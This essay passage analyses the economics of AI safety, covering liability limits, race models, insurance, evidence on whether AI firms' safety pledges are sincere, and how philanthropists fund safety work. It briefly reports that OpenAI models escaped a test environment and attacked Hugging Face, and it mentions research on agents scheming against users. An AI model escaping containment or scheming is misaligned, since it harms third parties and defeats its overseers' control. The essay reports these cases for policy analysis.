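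Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks. The cost function describes common errors that decline steadily as training data grows and for which firms face fines or lost reputation. It would not fit a disaster that mostly harmed third parties and that no firm could afford to pay for.

### When a company can't pay for the harm

Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they could not pay the full damages that a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 in damages just like one that would cost $30,000, because they can lose no more than they have. Companies' losses are limited in the same way, so an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, most of which would fall on others.

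Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so it expects to pay at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. If a $2 billion fix would remove the risk, society would gain $8 billion overall, but the company would lose at least $1 billion, so it rejects the fix. Perfect courts would not change this, because the company can pay for at most a tenth of the harm.

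However, the company's incentive also depends on which liability rule courts apply. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a cheaper fix costs $0.8 billion and halves the risk, preventing $5 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, the fix saves the company only $0.5 billion, so the company declines it. If a negligence court would accept the fix as proper care, the company avoids all liability and saves $1 billion, so it buys the fix. Shavell concluded that the problem is less severe under negligence for this reason. But the court has to know what proper care is, which is difficult when researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that a model can be switched off.

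Trout argues that the judgment-proof problem is not the main one for the largest AI companies. He asks whether they could pay $20 billion, which he chose because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Using figures from mid-2025, he thought that many of the start-ups could not, but the leading ones have grown a great deal since. A catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion, so being able to pay that much doesn't settle the matter. The company in the example could easily pay it and would still reject the fix. Its market value also overstates what victims could collect, since its shares would probably collapse after the disaster.

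Trout's other argument is more persuasive. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks they are more worried about falling behind.

### When companies race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and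 at *e* = 1 it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than a competitor's win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. However, the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The table uses *µ* = 1.

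| Teams | Enmity | Safety level chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Each team cuts safety because it fears losing the race, even though all of them would suffer in a disaster. More information can make this worse. In the model, with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, whether or not it also learns its competitor's. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take more risks. Published evaluations might therefore do some harm by showing companies where they stand, although the model leaves out their main benefit, revealing unknown dangers.

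The model describes a single race with a finish line, but real competition may be less intense. Askell and colleagues note that companies sometimes do better by going second, because they can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before they commit. If being first brings little advantage, a company has little reason to cut safety to get there. But start-ups that lose money may not be able to wait, because investors could abandon them if they stall.

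A little experimental evidence suggests that falling behind affects people's choices in an AI race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' choices depended on their position in the race, their opponent's behaviour and how the first round had gone. These patterns came from exploratory analyses that were not planned in advance. The race was also short, and the participants themselves bore its risks, so the experiment could not show how people behave when strangers bear the harm.

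*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much slower three companies would go if a common rule bound them all. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. The racing figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose that speed. The model can't be used to predict how fast companies will go, but it shows how a race could leave the companies themselves worse off, since the common rule maximises their joint payoff and ignores losses to everyone else.

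Gan also separates two reasons companies go too fast. Each wants to win, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The desire to win explains about 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. These figures average the results of removing the two causes in either order, and the order makes a considerable difference. Making a company pay for its share of the harm would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

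### Changing what pays

Companies might slow down together if each expected the others to do so. Askell and colleagues argue that this is more likely when companies trust one another, and when all of them would gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if nobody did. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only one to cooperate and gains little by cheating. Joint safety research could build trust, and outside oversight could make cheating easier to spot. Companies would also mind losing less if, for example, they owned shares in one another. In the race model, two teams eliminate the risk of disaster by reducing their enmity, which is how much each minds losing to the other, from 1 to 0.5.

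In Gan's model, a company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves far less, because its competitors slow down only part of the way. A company could therefore sincerely want stricter safety but refuse to adopt it first, and lobby for a rule that binds everyone. Microsoft took a similar position on facial recognition when it asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing the technology's risks. That investment might not have been profitable for a company that made it voluntarily.

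A minimum standard has to cover what companies compete on. In Gan's model, making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while a common limit on research cuts it to 4%. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, such audits could lower the risk without slowing the race.

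Large enough liability could also change the result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which companies deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. They stop once their private liability reaches twice the model's measure of ruin. Sharing the winner's prize also weakens the incentive to deploy first. But liability works only if companies can pay, so the judgment-proof problem applies here too.

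Compulsory insurance is the usual answer to that problem, because companies that can't pay for the harm they cause have little reason to buy cover voluntarily. Full cover for the company in the example would cost $10 billion at a fair price, and nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that it could otherwise leave to its victims. If the law made it buy the cover, the $2 billion fix would save it the $10 billion premium, provided the insurer could check that the fix was in place. If a careless company pays the same premium as a careful one, insurance removes its financial reason to take care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken it when they can't.

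Insurers can also pay only a limited amount. Adding $20 billion of cover to the company's own $100 billion would raise its expected payment from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, which is still too little to justify the $2 billion fix. Insurers could hardly cover the full $1 trillion, since according to Trout, all US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of only about $1.1 trillion.

Trout nevertheless thinks insurance could do more than price the risk. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed copying the nuclear industry by making developers alone liable for AI catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they were careless, and requiring them to insure against that liability. His later article favours a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally one they own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents,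 which would give it a reason to insist on minimum precautions and to share the cost of safety research. Car insurers similarly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout doesn't expect an insurer to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' products.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure risks too large for any private insurer and charge each developer a fee based on the danger it creates. If a catastrophe would leave nobody to compensate, the fee would be a tax on risk. Some of the money would go to safety research, with public funds adding to what developers chose to give each project. The fees would depend on estimates from experts, including the developers, who would have an interest in keeping the estimates low. Trout suggests a scoring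 method that rewards honest answers, but no one could check the estimates against a record of past catastrophes.

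## Do AI companies act on the motives they state?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit", even when critics accused it of hype or of seeking rules in its own favour. OpenAI has also said that it is motivated by fear of what AI might do. When it announced a new safety team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it warned that AI much smarter than people could lead to human extinction.

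The leaders of these companies may fund safety work because they are afraid, or because it wins customers, staff and favourable rules, in which case they would spend about as much if they feared nothing. Most of what the companies do fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either. As an illustration with invented percentages, if the two explanations start out equally likely, and a company would publish safety research 95% of the time if its leaders were afraid and 80% of the time if its motives were purely commercial, publication raises the chance that they are afraid only from 50% to 54%. Delaying a profitable product after finding a danger is stronger evidence. If frightened leaders would do so 40% of the time and purely commercial ones 5%, a delay raises the chance from 50% to 89%. The best evidence comes from cases where safety costs money that the company doesn't expect to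 get back, or where outsiders can't check what it does.

Even then, a company that doesn't slow down may still be frightened, since slowing down alone achieves little in Gan's model. Amodei's strategy also makes the two explanations harder to separate, because it tries to make safety commercially useful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits join because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterwards. If he is right, safety helps Anthropic recruit, as the commercial explanation predicts. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and those occasions would be better evidence of sincerity.

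### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had already secured to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Its new Superalignment team was to lead the work under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year later, after both leaders resigned. Citing half a dozen sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team never got close to 20%. Managers also routinely refused its requests for extra computing power between quarterly budgets. The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by the newsletter Tech Brew.

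It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The pledge was also a share of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, so it did not grow with the company. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be only about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year. In August 2024, the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to safety efforts across the entire company. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it limited the pledge to controlling AI much smarter than people, and listed work on the safety of current products as additional.

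Commercial motives explain this record well. The announcement, which was also a job advertisement, brought OpenAI publicity at once, while the expense was left for later and OpenAI gave no measure that would let anyone check it. However, Sutskever and Leike seem to have meant what they wrote. Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023, lost when staff rebelled, and never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power then got worse, though another said it had troubled the team from the start. A leader's fear affects the budget only while that leader has influence over it, so it may be a mistake to ask whether OpenAI as a whole was sincere.

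When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and promised to put more effort into safety as models improved, with more emphasis on testing the models under development than on theories about future ones. According to an article in Lawfare, people who consider AI deadly would leave perhaps the best place to make it safe only if they had concluded that OpenAI had abandoned the work. This is too strong, because Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and may have preferred the support it offered. His account is still useful evidence, because he had seen budgets that outsiders hadn't.

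### More closures and shorter tests

OpenAI continued to reorganise its safety work. In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team was meant to promote the company's aim of making AI benefit everyone. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left by August.

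*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more serious and more disputed case. The Financial Times had reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety (statement also carried in ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). In both accounts, senior people in separate teams now handle separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

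Moving safety staff into other teams doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety work. After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, Holmes defended the idea of placing the team's researchers in the wider research organisation in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt it. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may find problems sooner. But they also have a manager with a product to finish, and no separate budget that outsiders could follow. We can therefore infer little about motives from a closure unless we know what happened to the staff's time and computing power, which OpenAI hasn't published.

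Testing conflicts more clearly with a company's commercial interests, because every extra week delays a product. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from 2025, collected several examples. Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report for its flagship model, and the first version lacked detail. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. OpenAI also released an update that made its GPT-4o model agree with almost anything a user told it, and withdrew it after complaints. Days earlier, an employee had boasted that it was the company's fastest update to that model line. These examples fit the commercial explanation better, although automation can shorten tests without weakening them.

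Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had rewritten its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings and removed every reference to safety in the 2025 form. A company that talked about safety only for show would have little reason to delete the word, since keeping it takes no effort. But a company might delete it for fear that a court or regulator would one day hold it to a commitment to safety.

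### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise than OpenAI did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set the level of protection each model needed according to its capabilities. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protection in place in time.

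Anthropic kept the promise while doing so was practical. In May 2025 it activated the third level of protection, including programs that scan questions and answers for dangerous content. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that it couldn't tell clearly from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, that US politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research institute RAND had judged that the security needed against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

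Many outsiders saw this as a broken promise. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would much interfere with its business. The timing supports them. Anthropic says it could meet the third level at reasonable cost but that this might not be true of higher levels, and it withdrew the promise before it had to meet those.

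A frightened company might have done the same if it believed that pausing would only hand the lead to someone less careful. Anthropic also considered defining the higher levels so weakly that it would always meet them, but it announced the change instead, which drew more criticism than quietly weakening the levels would have. The argument about losing the lead, however, could justify almost any retreat. If Anthropic may always continue because others will, its fear doesn't affect how fast it goes, though it may still affect the quality of its safeguards.

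Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does include promises that depend on competitors, and has an appendix on them. TIME reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's leaders decide whether these conditions hold. Anthropic can also revise the policy easily, and issued three further versions in the three months after February.

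Public goals have replaced many of the hard commitments. One goal was to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed when it set the goal, so the goal wasn't trivial. Still, the company chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result itself, and the goal didn't require it to delay a model.

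### Products held back

Companies have sometimes withheld AI systems. In February 2019, OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, saying people might use it to produce fake news. It published the full version that November. The delay brought OpenAI a great deal of attention and cost it little money, because it had no product to sell at the time.

Anthropic gave up more in 2022, when it had a working version of its chatbot Claude by the summer but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it was already famous when Claude became available to the public in March 2023. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up a commercial advantage for the sake of caution. It isn't conclusive, because they may not have known how much they were giving up, since hardly anyone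 expected a chatbot to become so popular.

The motives for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 are more mixed. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the recipients could use it to repair their own systems first. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else. However, announcing a model too dangerous for general release is also good advertising, and large customers were among those who got access, so caution and commercial interest could each explain the decision.

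### Gifts to outside researchers

Companies that want independent researchers to check AI systems can pay for that work. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, set up a fund for such research with several philanthropists. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the fund's size as more than $10 million. For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together had costs of about $47 billion in 2025, or roughly $10 million every two hours.

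The fund made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 recipients in the second round, who shared more than $5 million for projects such as detecting whether AI agents are scheming against their users. More than 100 applicants competed for the money, so a lack of proposals doesn't explain why the fund stayed small. The Forum has run the fund directly since its first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing in June 2025. Manifund found no new recipients in 2026 and concluded that the fund appeared to be winding down.

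Free riding may explain much of this, and a frightened company may prefer to spend the money on its own staff, whose work it can direct. Companies also give through other channels, including the UK government's Alignment Project. Even so, the size of the fund doesn't fit well with the idea that its founders consider outside checks essential, since they could have made it ten times larger with no noticeable effect on their finances.

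Companies that supply AI developers also fund safety research. Mercor, which provides experts to help train AI models, announced a $5 million fund for it in September 2026. Some of the support can be time from Mercor's own experts. Manifund notes that small start-ups are eligible only if they do not sell AI training data, which rules out Mercor's competitors. This condition shows that Mercor considered its own business, though a sincere donor could also reasonably decline to fund competitors.

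NVIDIA's promise of $250 million of computing power for UK research is much larger. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AI capability and safety must advance together", according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. UK companies in NVIDIA's network of cloud partners will deliver the computing power, according to NVIDIA's press release. These partners run NVIDIA's chips, so the gift creates business for NVIDIA's customers and trains researchers to use its products. It may also cost NVIDIA well under $250 million, depending on what it pays the partners.

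Most of the computing power is for the UK's wider AI safety and security researchers. Some will go to an Oxford-led laboratory working on AI that learns and adapts alongside people, a laboratory led by University College London that explores new open-source designs for AI, and robotics work at Imperial College London. Some of this research could make AI more capable as well as safer, which suits NVIDIA because it sells chips for both purposes. But whatever NVIDIA hoped to gain, researchers can still use the free computing power to make discoveries that protect people.

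### California's two bills

Companies have more to lose from laws than from making donations. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a milder bill, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

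OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter that August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for changes, including a limit on the state's power to penalise companies before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, which would have applied to his own company, xAI. Newsom vetoed it in September.

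SB 1047 would have placed nearly all of its costs on the leading companies and spared most start-ups, so it would have done little for them if they mainly wanted rules to keep small competitors out. Most of the leading companies fought it, apparently because they were reluctant to pay for compliance and lawsuits. OpenAI could consistently prefer a federal law to a state one, but no federal law was close to passing, so in practice it was choosing between SB 1047 and nothing. Anthropic's support is some evidence that it was sincere, since the bill would have exposed it to new lawsuits, but it gave that support only after weakening the bill.

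A second bill, SB 53, required less. It makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as complying if they had signed similar federal or European agreements. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, and pointed out that leading companies were already doing much of what it required. The maximum fine for a violation was about 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue that year. Anthropic's support is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice, because the rule was cheap and Anthropic already followed it.

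SB 53 grew out of the companies' own policies. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy hoping that others would copy it and governments would then turn such policies into law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months, and GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Amodei could fairly call this a success for the Race to the Top, though a critic could just as fairly say that the companies wrote the first draft of their own regulation. The law still lets each company decide what its plan contains, and change the plan if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

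### Election money

Investors and executives also try to influence who is elected to legislatures. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged, wants light national rules to replace state laws. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta has financed separate groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

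One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman might sincerely fear AI and still believe that 50 different state laws would do more harm than good. That explanation is harder to reconcile with an attack on Bores, whose act mainly requires companies to have the kind of safety plan that OpenAI already publishes.

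Anthropic's donation put it at odds with much of its industry and risked angering officials who favoured light regulation. But stricter rules might also help Anthropic, because they could impose on its competitors burdens it has already accepted. To tell whether it donated out of conscience or self-interest, we would need to know how it would respond to a rule that hurt it more than its competitors. Neither California bill was such a rule.

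### Who gains from the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape a rule meant to restrain them, or influence the people who enforce it, to serve their own interests. The classic account, George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argues that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. An AI safety law might do this by imposing a fixed cost. If compliance cost every company $20 million a year, that would be about 0.4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

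In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators in this way. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups are important customers that Anthropic does not want to harm. Altman had likewise told the Senate that strict rules should not burden small companies. An exemption addresses the argument about fixed costs, but not the charge that leading companies shape the law to match what they already do, which could disadvantage a large competitor with a different approach, such as letting anyone download its models.

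Critics of the industry can object to the rules a company wants without proving that its fear is fake, though they often assume otherwise. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) shows why, using bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because they closed the legal shops for a day. The bootleggers profited from the Baptists' moral argument, but neither group had to deceive the other, and a politician could please both.

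Self-interested allies can have their greatest effect on the details of a rule. Yandle gave the example of US air pollution rules from the 1970s, which made new coal-fired power plants install equipment to clean their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while eastern companies that mined high-sulphur coal wanted to stop power plants from switching to cleaner western coal. The resulting rules cut pollution at a higher cost than necessary.

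In AI, the same person may be both the Baptist, who supports a rule on principle, and the bootlegger, who profits from it. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was open to the possibility that his concern was genuine. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A shared limit on the pace of development might preserve Anthropic's lead, but it might also keep that lead from growing, which could be why Altman and Musk welcomed the idea. In Gan's model, companies that care only about themselves all gain from a shared limit, so their agreement to one isn't much evidence that they fear the technology.

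Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which would leave them free to use those capabilities themselves. Anthropic adopted one part of Amodei's plan on its own, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do so too. This is a real concession, because evaluators who can see a company's daily work may find things that embarrass it, but it needn't slow the company down.

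The following month, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite. All three provisions would help Anthropic, but they would also help its competitors, and a company might reasonably think that only a modest bill could pass. The safety advocates, who are the Baptists in this case, could object to the details only because someone had leaked the text.

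In November, Amodei published an outline for a tougher law. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators placed within AI companies. It would also limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves, and slow the most advanced development generally. Amodei writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. If Anthropic kept to the speed limits while its competitors did not, and lost sales as a result, its behaviour would be hard to explain by commercial motives.

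## Why do philanthropists pay, and how do they choose?

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz began funding AI safety about a decade ago with a $1 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit. This was years before ChatGPT, and hardly any voters were asking for safeguards. Forbes India's *Change agents* describes how the couple choose their causes. Tuna left journalism in 2011 to work on philanthropy and spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts. Many told her to fund causes she felt passionate about. She ignored this advice because most donors are fairly wealthy and healthy, and if they all followed their feelings, they would miss many of the people who most need help. Instead, she asks how many people a problem affects, how many others are working on it, and whether philanthropy could make real progress. Like-minded donors call these criteria importance, neglectedness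 and tractability.

### From malaria to AI

The criteria are closely associated with effective altruism, a loose movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces it to a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people agree that you should save a drowning child even if it ruins your clothes. Singer reasoned that distance makes no moral difference, so people who can afford it should also make sacrifices to save lives abroad. In 2007, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do. Coefficient Giving later grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Tuna and Moskovitz.

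Some effective altruists then treated distance in time the way Singer had treated distance in space. Singer recounts in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that they argued human extinction would also cost all future generations their lives, a loss so large that preventing it should come first. This view is a form of longtermism. Its supporters turned to AI partly because of the rationalists, a related online movement that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned since the 2000s that AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity.

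Donors can also come to support this cause without thinking about future generations. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) quotes Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), as writing that "literally everyone under the age of 60 is personally at risk". Tuna compares AI with nuclear power. She thinks early accidents led the United States to regulate the nuclear industry almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented those accidents and left more room for innovation. Someone who mainly wanted AI to flourish could agree with her.

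Critics of effective altruism object more to its method than to its generosity. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial republished by Hindustan Times, complains that effective altruists turn ethics into an optimisation problem and play down duties such as keeping promises or looking after family. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the doctrine gives the very rich a moral excuse to keep accumulating wealth, since they can count each new fortune as a step towards doing good. Both criticisms may be fair, but neither helps a donor decide whether money does more good in AI safety or in malaria prevention.

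### What the numbers can settle

The three criteria fit together as a product:

good done per dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in spending) × (percentage increase in spending ÷ dollars)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. In 2015, when Open Philanthropy gave $1.2 million to technical AI safety, another $1 million would have nearly doubled its giving. In 2026, $1 million is about 0.05% of what philanthropists expect to give. If only neglectedness had changed, a dollar would now do a tiny fraction of the good it did then. Donors who follow this reasoning and still give more must think the danger has grown or the work has become more productive.

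Suppose a donor is considering a $10 million grant for research on shutting AI systems down. A catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and the donor guesses that the grant would remove one part in 100,000 of the risk, however large the risk is. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the grant saves 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 800 lives on average.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
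|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | $125,000 |
| 1% | 800 | $12,500 |
| 10% | 8,000 | $1,250 |

For comparison, Singer reports that donors have directed more than $2.6 billion to the charities GiveWell recommends, and that GiveWell expects these gifts to save more than 340,000 lives, or roughly $7,600 per life. The AI grant is about six times better if the risk is 10%, and about 16 times worse if it is 0.1%. Informed people's estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of 100, so a donor who counts only people alive today can't use this calculation alone to choose between the two.

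If the donor also counts future people, and 100 times as many people would live in the future as are alive now, the cost per life falls about a hundredfold. The grant then saves lives at a lower cost than GiveWell's charities even at a risk of 0.1%, so the donor no longer needs to know whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. But the case then depends on the guess that $10 million removes one part in 100,000 of the risk, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check that guess against.

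The grant could also backfire. If it has a 60% chance of reducing the risk as planned and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, four-fifths of the expected benefit disappears. According to the editorial, for example, effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic for the sake of safety, but probably sped up AI by adding competitors.

Coefficient Giving can hold its health grants to a numerical standard. Forbes India reports that each dollar must do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Its AI grantmakers have no count of deaths or illnesses to work from, so their choices depend more on how they judge people and plans, and on who does the judging.

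### Coefficient Giving: one investigator and one approver

A Coefficient Giving grant usually starts with its staff, who look for promising work instead of waiting for applications. One grantmaker investigates, and Coefficient reports that a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. It has also shortened its investigations and cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants that clearly meet its standard. It approved the $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

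The staff also encourage organisations they already fund to ask for more, including bigger budgets for computing power and higher salaries to compete for talent. Most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. The $160 million for Resolution, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, is its largest AI safety grant and about 16% of what it expects to commit this year. Where no suitable organisation exists, Coefficient tries to create one. Through Project Tailwind, launched in September, it seeks founders for new safety organisations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, according to Manifund.

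Manifund counts 43 grants staff in Coefficient's AI-focused teams, so committing $1 billion would mean an average of about $23 million per person. With so few people, a long committee process for every grant would take a lot of staff time, and an applicant who waits half a year may lose the staff who made the project worth funding. But a second approver is more likely to catch an oversight than a mistaken belief that both people share. If the investigator and the approver both overestimate one line of research, nobody else has to agree before the money goes out. The risk is greatest with grants like Resolution's, because a new organisation has no record of its own to examine.

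### The Survival and Flourishing Fund: taking turns

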